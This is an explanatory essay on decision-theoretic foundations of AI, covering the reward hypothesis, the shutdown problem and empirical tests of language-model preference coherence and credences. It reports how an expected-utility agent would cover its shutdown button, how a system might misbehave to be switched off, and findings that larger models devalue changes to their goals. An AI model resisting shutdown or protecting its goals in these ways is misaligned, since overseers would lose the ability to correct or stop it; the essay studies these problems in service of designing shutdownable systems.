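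Most models separate the agent from its environment. The agent receives observations and sends out actions, and the environment can't affect its reasoning in any other way. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, is an extreme example. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers contains it. It therefore can't properly represent the possibility that its own hardware will be damaged. A real robot's processor can overheat, and another program may be able to read the robot's code. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the study of agents that are part of their environment *embedded agency*. They describe many problems that such agents face, but no theory can yet replace the standard model.

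A single utility function puts all outcomes on one scale. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and use those choices to estimate a score for any answer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone forced to choose between two answers she can't compare may choose differently the next day. The training process would then treat her inconsistency as a mistake, when it actually comes from a preferential gap that the forced choice hides. Sets of utility functions and ordered lists of utilities both avoid the single scale, and researchers have used versions of both to design systems that people can switch off.

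### From histories to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards it receives as it acts. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

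Suppose an agent has preferences among lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. We could then define the reward for a step as whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far. But this reward might depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it could require remembering the whole history. Designers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

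This requires a fifth axiom, which concerns what happens when we put the same step *t* in front of two histories. The step may shrink the difference in utility between them, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor. With γ(*t*) for this factor, which lies between 0 and 1, the axiom implies that for any histories A and B

*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(A) − *u*(B))

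The axiom is stated in terms of preferences alone. If γ(*t*) is 1, it requires an agent facing an even chance of A or B to be indifferent to which of them the extra step delays. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot delivers medicine or leaflets, and the robot can plan to charge for ten minutes before one job but not the other. With a γ(*t*) of 1, it must be indifferent between delaying the medicine and delaying the leaflets. Most people would rather delay the leaflets. Setting γ(*t*) to 0.9 and giving no reward for charging allows for this preference, because the delay then reduces the value of whatever follows by a tenth.

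Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward *r* represents them, with

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this formula repeatedly gives a sum of discounted rewards. The discount can differ from step to step, whereas many systems use a single fixed rate.

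Some sensible goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the robot should normally serve the hospital before the school, but should serve the school first if it has promised to. Putting the promise in front of the two histories reverses the preference between them, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. The designer could fix this by adding a list of promises to what the robot observes at each step. But if the designer had to add a record of everything the robot had done, the reward would again depend on the whole history. So the reward hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others, and a designer who uses a simple reward has already limited which goals the system can have.

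### Shutdown without complete preferences

Designers can also choose whether an agent satisfies the original four axioms. Suppose the robot expects to deliver ten parcels if it runs until evening and five if someone switches it off at noon, which has a 50% chance of happening. The robot could lower this chance to 10% by covering its off button, but it would then deliver one parcel fewer in either case.

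| | Off at noon | Runs until evening | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 parcels (50%) | 10 parcels (50%) | 7.5 |
| Cover the button | 4 parcels (10%) | 9 parcels (90%) | 8.5 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of parcels will cover its shutdown button. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under several conditions including completeness, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen if nobody pressed it, and will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference.

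A designer could keep all the axioms and change the utility function instead. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that makes shutting down worth exactly as much as carrying on. The robot would then have no reason to cover its shutdown button, but also no reason to repair the button if it broke. Others have suggested giving a system the goal of shutting itself down, and making useful work the way to achieve it. Such a system might misbehave on purpose so that people would switch it off.

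Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose giving up completeness. They want an agent to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, a delivery robot would prefer delivering ten parcels before an evening shutdown to delivering nine, but would have no preference between either of these and delivering five before a noon shutdown. It can't be indifferent between the noon option and both evening options, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between nine parcels and ten, so it has a preferential gap. They define preference by behaviour, and say that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

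This doesn't settle whether the robot will cover the button, because both of its options could lead to either length. The proposal also assumes that an agent with no preference between two things won give up nothing to make one of them more likely. Someone who is happy to decide by tossing a coin, for example, would be foolish to pay for a biased one. Under this assumption, the robot would leave the button alone, since by covering it the robot would lose a parcel at noon and a parcel in the evening. A further assumption is that resisting shutdown always means giving something up. Thornley and colleagues call their defence of these assumptions plausible but somewhat speculative.

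They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that extends it to eight. The best coin an agent can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. The agent goes through the same grid many times, and its reward for a coin is

0.9^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. If its first run was long, the reward on the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 for another long run and 1.05 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half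 the time and always collect the most valuable coin it can reach in a run of that length.

Ten agents learned from this reward and ten from a conventional one, which equals the value of each coin collected. *Neutrality* is 1 if an agent chooses each run length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the run's length.

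| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| New reward | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A second experiment left out the division by *m*, since a designer may not know the most a system could achieve. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.1 to 10. That is a fairly low threshold, because an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time scores 0.5.

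*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In the October 2026 version, networks trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness on grids they had not seen before. Networks trained with the conventional reward scored 0 for neutrality and at most 0.67 for usefulness. Four language models also faced written choices much like the one about covering the button. After training with the new reward, they were 5 to 20 percentage points less likely to pay for a later shutdown than after conventional training, but all four still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more. So the assumption that links random choice to a refusal to pay has some support, but these models are far from satisfying it.

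Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the design has drawbacks that are too great. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off keeping the money he owes in tax. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that it could achieve more by running for longer. On the example grid, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects 2.5 on average, while one that always extends the run can collect 3. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, yet both agents would score 1 for usefulness.

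Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss is intended when a robot would otherwise cover its off button, but it also applies when the robot could run longer by harmless means. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a neutral robot would not stop to recharge when recharging meant fewer deliveries for every length of time it might run.

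Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. An agent that cares about people's wishes would care whether it had tampered, especially after someone had asked it to shut down. It would also take the request as evidence that carrying on might do harm. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

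Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a safeguard for systems that training has given the wrong goals, and such systems may not care about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that a system can fail to do everything we want and still care enough about us not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The safeguard's value therefore depends on how badly training is likely to go wrong, which neither the theorem nor the grid experiments can show.

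### Shutdown without continuity

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. Suppose the robot adds 20 to its utility for obeying a shutdown instruction and 1 for each parcel it delivers. It will obey if it has 15 parcels left, but not if it has 25. Whatever number we choose for obedience, enough parcels could outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, with parcels counting only as a tie-breaker. Obedience depends on what the person says, so if she tells the robot to carry on, it should. They suggest that a language model could similarly give its developer's instructions absolute priority over a user's.

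Unlike the neutral robot, this one can value a longer working day and still shut down when someone tells it to. But it cannot trade a tiny risk of disobedience for a large benefit. It would lose every parcel to make obedience very slightly more likely, just as the earlier robot would take a week-long detour to make a parcel very slightly safer. Giving obedience a large but finite utility would avoid this if the value of deliveries had an upper limit, but the robot would then accept some small risk of disobeying.

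The designer must also choose the first item in the list carefully. If that item is the probability of obeying whatever instructions arrive, and the robot thinks it might fail to carry one out, then the robot has an overriding reason to stop people from giving it instructions.

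## What tests of language models have found

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) reported that a utility function fits the choices of large language models well, and that the fit improves as models grow. The good fit is surprising because developers train models to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, without specifying a utility function. Several groups tested the paper's claim in 2026, and another group ran a similar test on models' credences. In these experiments, "the model prefers A to B" means only that it chooses A more often.

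### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and calculated the percentage of times the model chose each outcome.

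They then looked for utilities that would explain the percentages. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The chance that the model picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A distance of 1 gives 84%, and a distance of 2 gives 98%. Suppose a model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, and all three outcomes have the same variance. A is then two steps above C, so the model should pick A over C 98% of the time. If its choices had no overall order, predictions like this would often fail.

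The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models. When Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random, they found a cycle less than 1% of the time for the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

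They also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole. In larger models, this utility was closer to the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. This was also true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates.

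This is weaker evidence for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms than it seems. In the theorem, utilities are defined by an agent's choices among gambles, but these utilities depend on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. Suppose a model picks late delivery over no delivery 98% of the time, and on-time delivery over late delivery 84% of the time. With equal variances, the first difference in utility is about twice the second, so late delivery gets a utility of about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model might be indifferent between late delivery and an 85% chance of on-time delivery, and satisfy all four axioms with a utility of 0.85. It would fail the test only because its consistency doesn't accurately predict its attitude to risk. Pairs of gambles like Allais's would make a better test, since certain combinations of choices violate the axioms whatever the utilities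 are.

### Cycles and rankings

Cycles are also rare in simple choices about money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not reason first. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Four models did so every time, seven in 96% to 99% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 86%. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, all 12 models preferred it.

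Buchanan and Foster could also describe each model's attitude to risk with a simple utility function:

value = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

β was positive for every model, which means they were all averse to risk, but it ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the riskier portfolio is worth 3 and the safer one about 4.1. With GPT-4o mini's β of 0.004, the riskier portfolio is worth 6 and the safer one 4.5. So if a customer gave no instructions, GPT-4o would choose the safer portfolio for her and GPT-4o mini would choose the riskier one, even though both models come from the same company.

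Models' choices were less orderly when the comparisons were harder. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) studied seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories in which somebody violates a principle and asked which violation was worse, again with no reasoning beforehand. They presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

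In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more frequent answers about which violation in each pair was worse formed a single ranking. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or changed whether the model had one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and as the second least bad after it.

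A model might draw at random on several rankings rather than have just one, like a crowd of people with different opinions. If every ranking puts A above B and B above C, then every ranking also puts A above C. So if a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, its choices don't fit any mixture of rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted such a mixture.

A success rate of 36 out of 60 can't be compared directly with a cycle rate below 1%, because seven principles contain 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them prevents a consistent ranking. If each group had a 1.5% chance of a cycle, independently of the others, about 41% of the sets would fail. The groups share pairs, so their failures are not independent and the true rate may be higher. Random answers would form a ranking only about once in 416 sets, so these models' answers are much more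 ordered than chance would produce.

The changes in ranking seem to me the more serious problem, because averaging can hide them. Suppose a model is asked to choose between drinks in two different wordings.

| Chance of choosing | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Coffee over cocoa | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Cocoa over tea | 60% | 10% | 35% |

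Under each wording the preferences form a cycle, but the averages rank tea first, cocoa second and coffee third. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, four of the five models had a ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. However, the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so some of the coherence they found may come from the averaging.

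### Changing the question

If a model has a utility function, we should be able to predict its choices when an outcome changes slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making the outcomes in some of Mazeika and colleagues' statements gradually better or worse. For example, a treatment that slows a disease could become one that stops it, and then one that cures it. Ajayi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each statement, had human reviewers and GPT-5.5 check them, and kept 100 of the resulting seven-step "ladders".

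They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. They counted a sequence of seven results as a pass only if the share of wins never fell from one step to the next.

Across 16 model configurations, with reasoning on or off, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could identify the better of two versions of the same statement, choosing it 97% of the time. Many of them preferred A to B and an improved A to A, but chose B more often against the improved A than against the original. If they choose B over the improved A more than half the time, their preferences form a cycle.

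Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. With reasoning on, 89% of the sequences about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. They also found that larger models did not clearly do better. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 41% and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 54%.

Their score is too strict about small drops, since a fall from ten wins in 20 to nine counts as a failure even if the wins rise overall. In a statistical test, 77% of the sequences had a significant rising trend. The score is also too lenient, because a flat sequence passes. If a model always answered "A", the improving option would win exactly half the time at every step, because Ajayi and colleagues swap the order of the options, and the model would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest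 share of sequences with a rising trend, 58%. Some flat sequences are reasonable, since even a treatment that only slows a disease should beat a pet parrot every time. The score does not distinguish these from sequences in which the model's choices should change with the improvement but don't.

Utilities should also be the same however we measure them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked about flights, apartments or hotels. For some questions, the models had to estimate the most the person would pay for one item. For others, they had to estimate the change in one offer's price that would make the person indifferent between it and another offer.

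Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $500 for one that costs $360. Her surplus is then $180 on the cheaper flight and $140 on the more expensive one, so the more expensive flight would have to cost $40 less for her to be indifferent between them. If the model's estimate is $10 when we ask for this price cut directly, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

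Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions, 15 times each, and grouped them into nine tests by topic and description. Five of the models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. Even the best-fitting utilities were off by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13% of the direct comparisons.

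These are judgements about what somebody else would pay, so they do not show that the models' own preferences are incoherent. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she has already spent. Someone whose utility for money is curved, like Ben's, could fail the test and still satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and Ford and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Their results are more useful as a warning to designers who let a model estimate a customer's utilities and then act on them.

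### Preferences as incentives

Mazeika and colleagues think fitted utilities partly guide what models do. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also found that larger models value some situations as means to others. For example, if a good result is worth 1 and a bad result 0, a situation with a 70% chance of leading to the good result should be worth 0.7, and one with a 20% chance should be worth 0.2. In 20 small examples of this kind, the utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic.

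Some of these utilities are alarming if they guide behaviour. The fitted values for GPT-4o imply that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed, as Omohundro's argument about protecting one's goals would lead us to expect. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

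Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for the outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about policies and about saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

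Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was the best. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

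| What differed between the two versions | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for greater effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% result is not significantly different from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Preferred outcomes had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of them. So the models were capable of better work, and the judges could detect it, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not lead the models to produce it.

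This does not prove that the models have no preferences. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still work equally hard whichever gets the fee. A model may also treat the sponsor as fictional. But an agent with a goal takes some steps toward it, and these models took none when all they had to do was perform a task better. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. Fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model will recommend much better than what it will work for.

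Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. The activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but researchers would have to alter the activity to tell whether it causes the model's choices.

### Stated probabilities

Language models also state credences. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used Dutch books to measure how incoherent these credences are. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. Four ranges covered every possible return, and combinations of them made 14 events. In the main test, they asked about each event in a separate session so that a model could not see its other answers.

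By de Finetti's theorem, somebody who bets at the stated probabilities can guarantee a profit whenever they break the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar had a computer find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit for each unit staked, and used that profit as their measure. In one case, a model gave these answers, where the returns are in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
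- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two should add up to the third, which is 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. Suppose we buy a third of a £1 ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a £1 ticket on the wide range. We pay £0.7833/3 and receive £0.8167/3, a gain of about 1.1p. If the return falls in the wide range, it falls in exactly one of the narrow ranges, so we collect a third of a pound and pay out the same amount. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. We keep the 1.1p either way, and since our stakes add up to £1, the measure is 0.0111.

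The measure is also the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. If we raise the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lower that of the wide range by the same amount, the first two add up to the third. Ann, who had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, would score 0.1.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged a score of 0.002, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199. Someone with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain would score about the same as Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for no more than 0.00005.

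More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, although the models' average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The correlation fits Joyce's argument that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. But a more capable model might be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it much more accurate.

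A model could be perfectly coherent and still useless. Andrews and Sarkar point out that no Dutch book can be made against a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The same is true of a model that gives each of the four ranges a probability of 25% without using the data. A model trained only to lower its score on this measure could learn to give answers like these, so developers would have to reward accuracy as well.

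The scores also depend on the prompt. Models were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. In tests on GPT-OSS-120B, a summary of past returns made the answers more coherent, a news headline about the company made them less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold. If irrelevant details change a model's answer, it is hard to say which answer is its credence. Andrews and Sarkar therefore claim to measure only the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to any beliefs. The measure also compares probabilities for the same evidence, so it does not test whether a model would revise them correctly after learning something new.

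### Completeness and independence

None of the experiments on preferences shows that a model's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a rough sign of completeness, because larger models more often gave the same answer when the wording or order changed. But completeness allows indifference, and an indifferent agent may well answer at random. An agent with incomplete preferences can also be decisive. If Nia could reply only with "A" or "B", she would have to name a job despite her preferential gap. If she always named the Cardiff job out of habit, she would seem to prefer it.

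Buchanan and Foster found that language models can choose decisively without having a preference. When offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models strongly favoured one of the labels. Because the portfolios were identical, this consistency came only from the way the question was laid out. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this in their other tests by swapping the labels.

A small improvement to one option could reveal a gap. Suppose a model chose Nia's vet's job over her music job half the time, and still did so when we added £100 and then £200 to the vet's salary, although it always preferred the higher salary between two versions of the vet's job. That would suggest a gap, unless the model was just choosing by position. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are well suited to this test, but their scoring counts a sequence that stays at one half as an ordinary pass.

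The names of some measures can also mislead. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score is the probability that a model answers with one of the labels it was offered. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. The score measures how well the model follows a format, not whether it can compare the portfolios. Their "continuity" score concerns gradual changes in a portfolio's return and risk, not gambles between a better and a worse outcome.

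Buchanan and Foster tested "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the name most likely to cause confusion. They added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, and checked whether this changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The score is 1 if the odds stay the same, and 2/(1 + *k*) if they change by a factor of *k*. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 0.92, a change of about 17%, and Gemma 4 31B did worst with 0.12, a factor of about 15. The models usually kept the same favourite, so the extra portfolio mainly affected how strongly they favoured it.

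The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence is about mixing lotteries, not adding options to a menu. Someone with Allais's preferences violates it even though she only ever chooses between two gambles. Sen's guest chooses a different cake when the menu changes, but no lottery is involved. The low scores therefore show that the models are sensitive to how we present a choice, but they don't show whether the models satisfy the axiom.

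### Reasoning and newer models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms on several families of models and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. Ajayi and colleagues found a similar benefit in most of their comparisons. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41% to 59% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 54% to 74%, although it lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

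Reasoning may help because the model works out the answer by a rule. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected money if nobody tells them what to aim for. An agent that does this will satisfy the axioms when choosing between sums of money, but we can infer little from that about how it would compare other things, such as a parrot and a change in the law. A prompt could also easily override the rule. When told to show mild fear, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, never gambled, however good the odds.

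The studies cover models of very different ages:

| Study | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | choices between outcomes | 23, including GPT-4o |
| Buchanan and Foster | investment portfolios | 12, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
| Wasson and colleagues | moral violations | 5, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Ajayi and colleagues | improved and worsened outcomes | 16 configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
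| Ford and colleagues | prices for a described person | 6, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Zhou and Ackerman | preferred outcomes as incentives | 7, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | probabilities of stock returns | 15, including GPT-OSS-120B |

By October 2026, GPT-4o was several generations old, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer flagship models than any in the table. Developers also now sell many of their models with reasoning switched on, whereas the studies by Buchanan and Foster and by Wasson and colleagues covered only answers given without reasoning. Current systems may therefore be more coherent than these figures suggest. But Mazeika and colleagues' trend doesn't make this a safe assumption, because Ajayi and colleagues found that a larger model could be less coherent than a smaller one from the same family.
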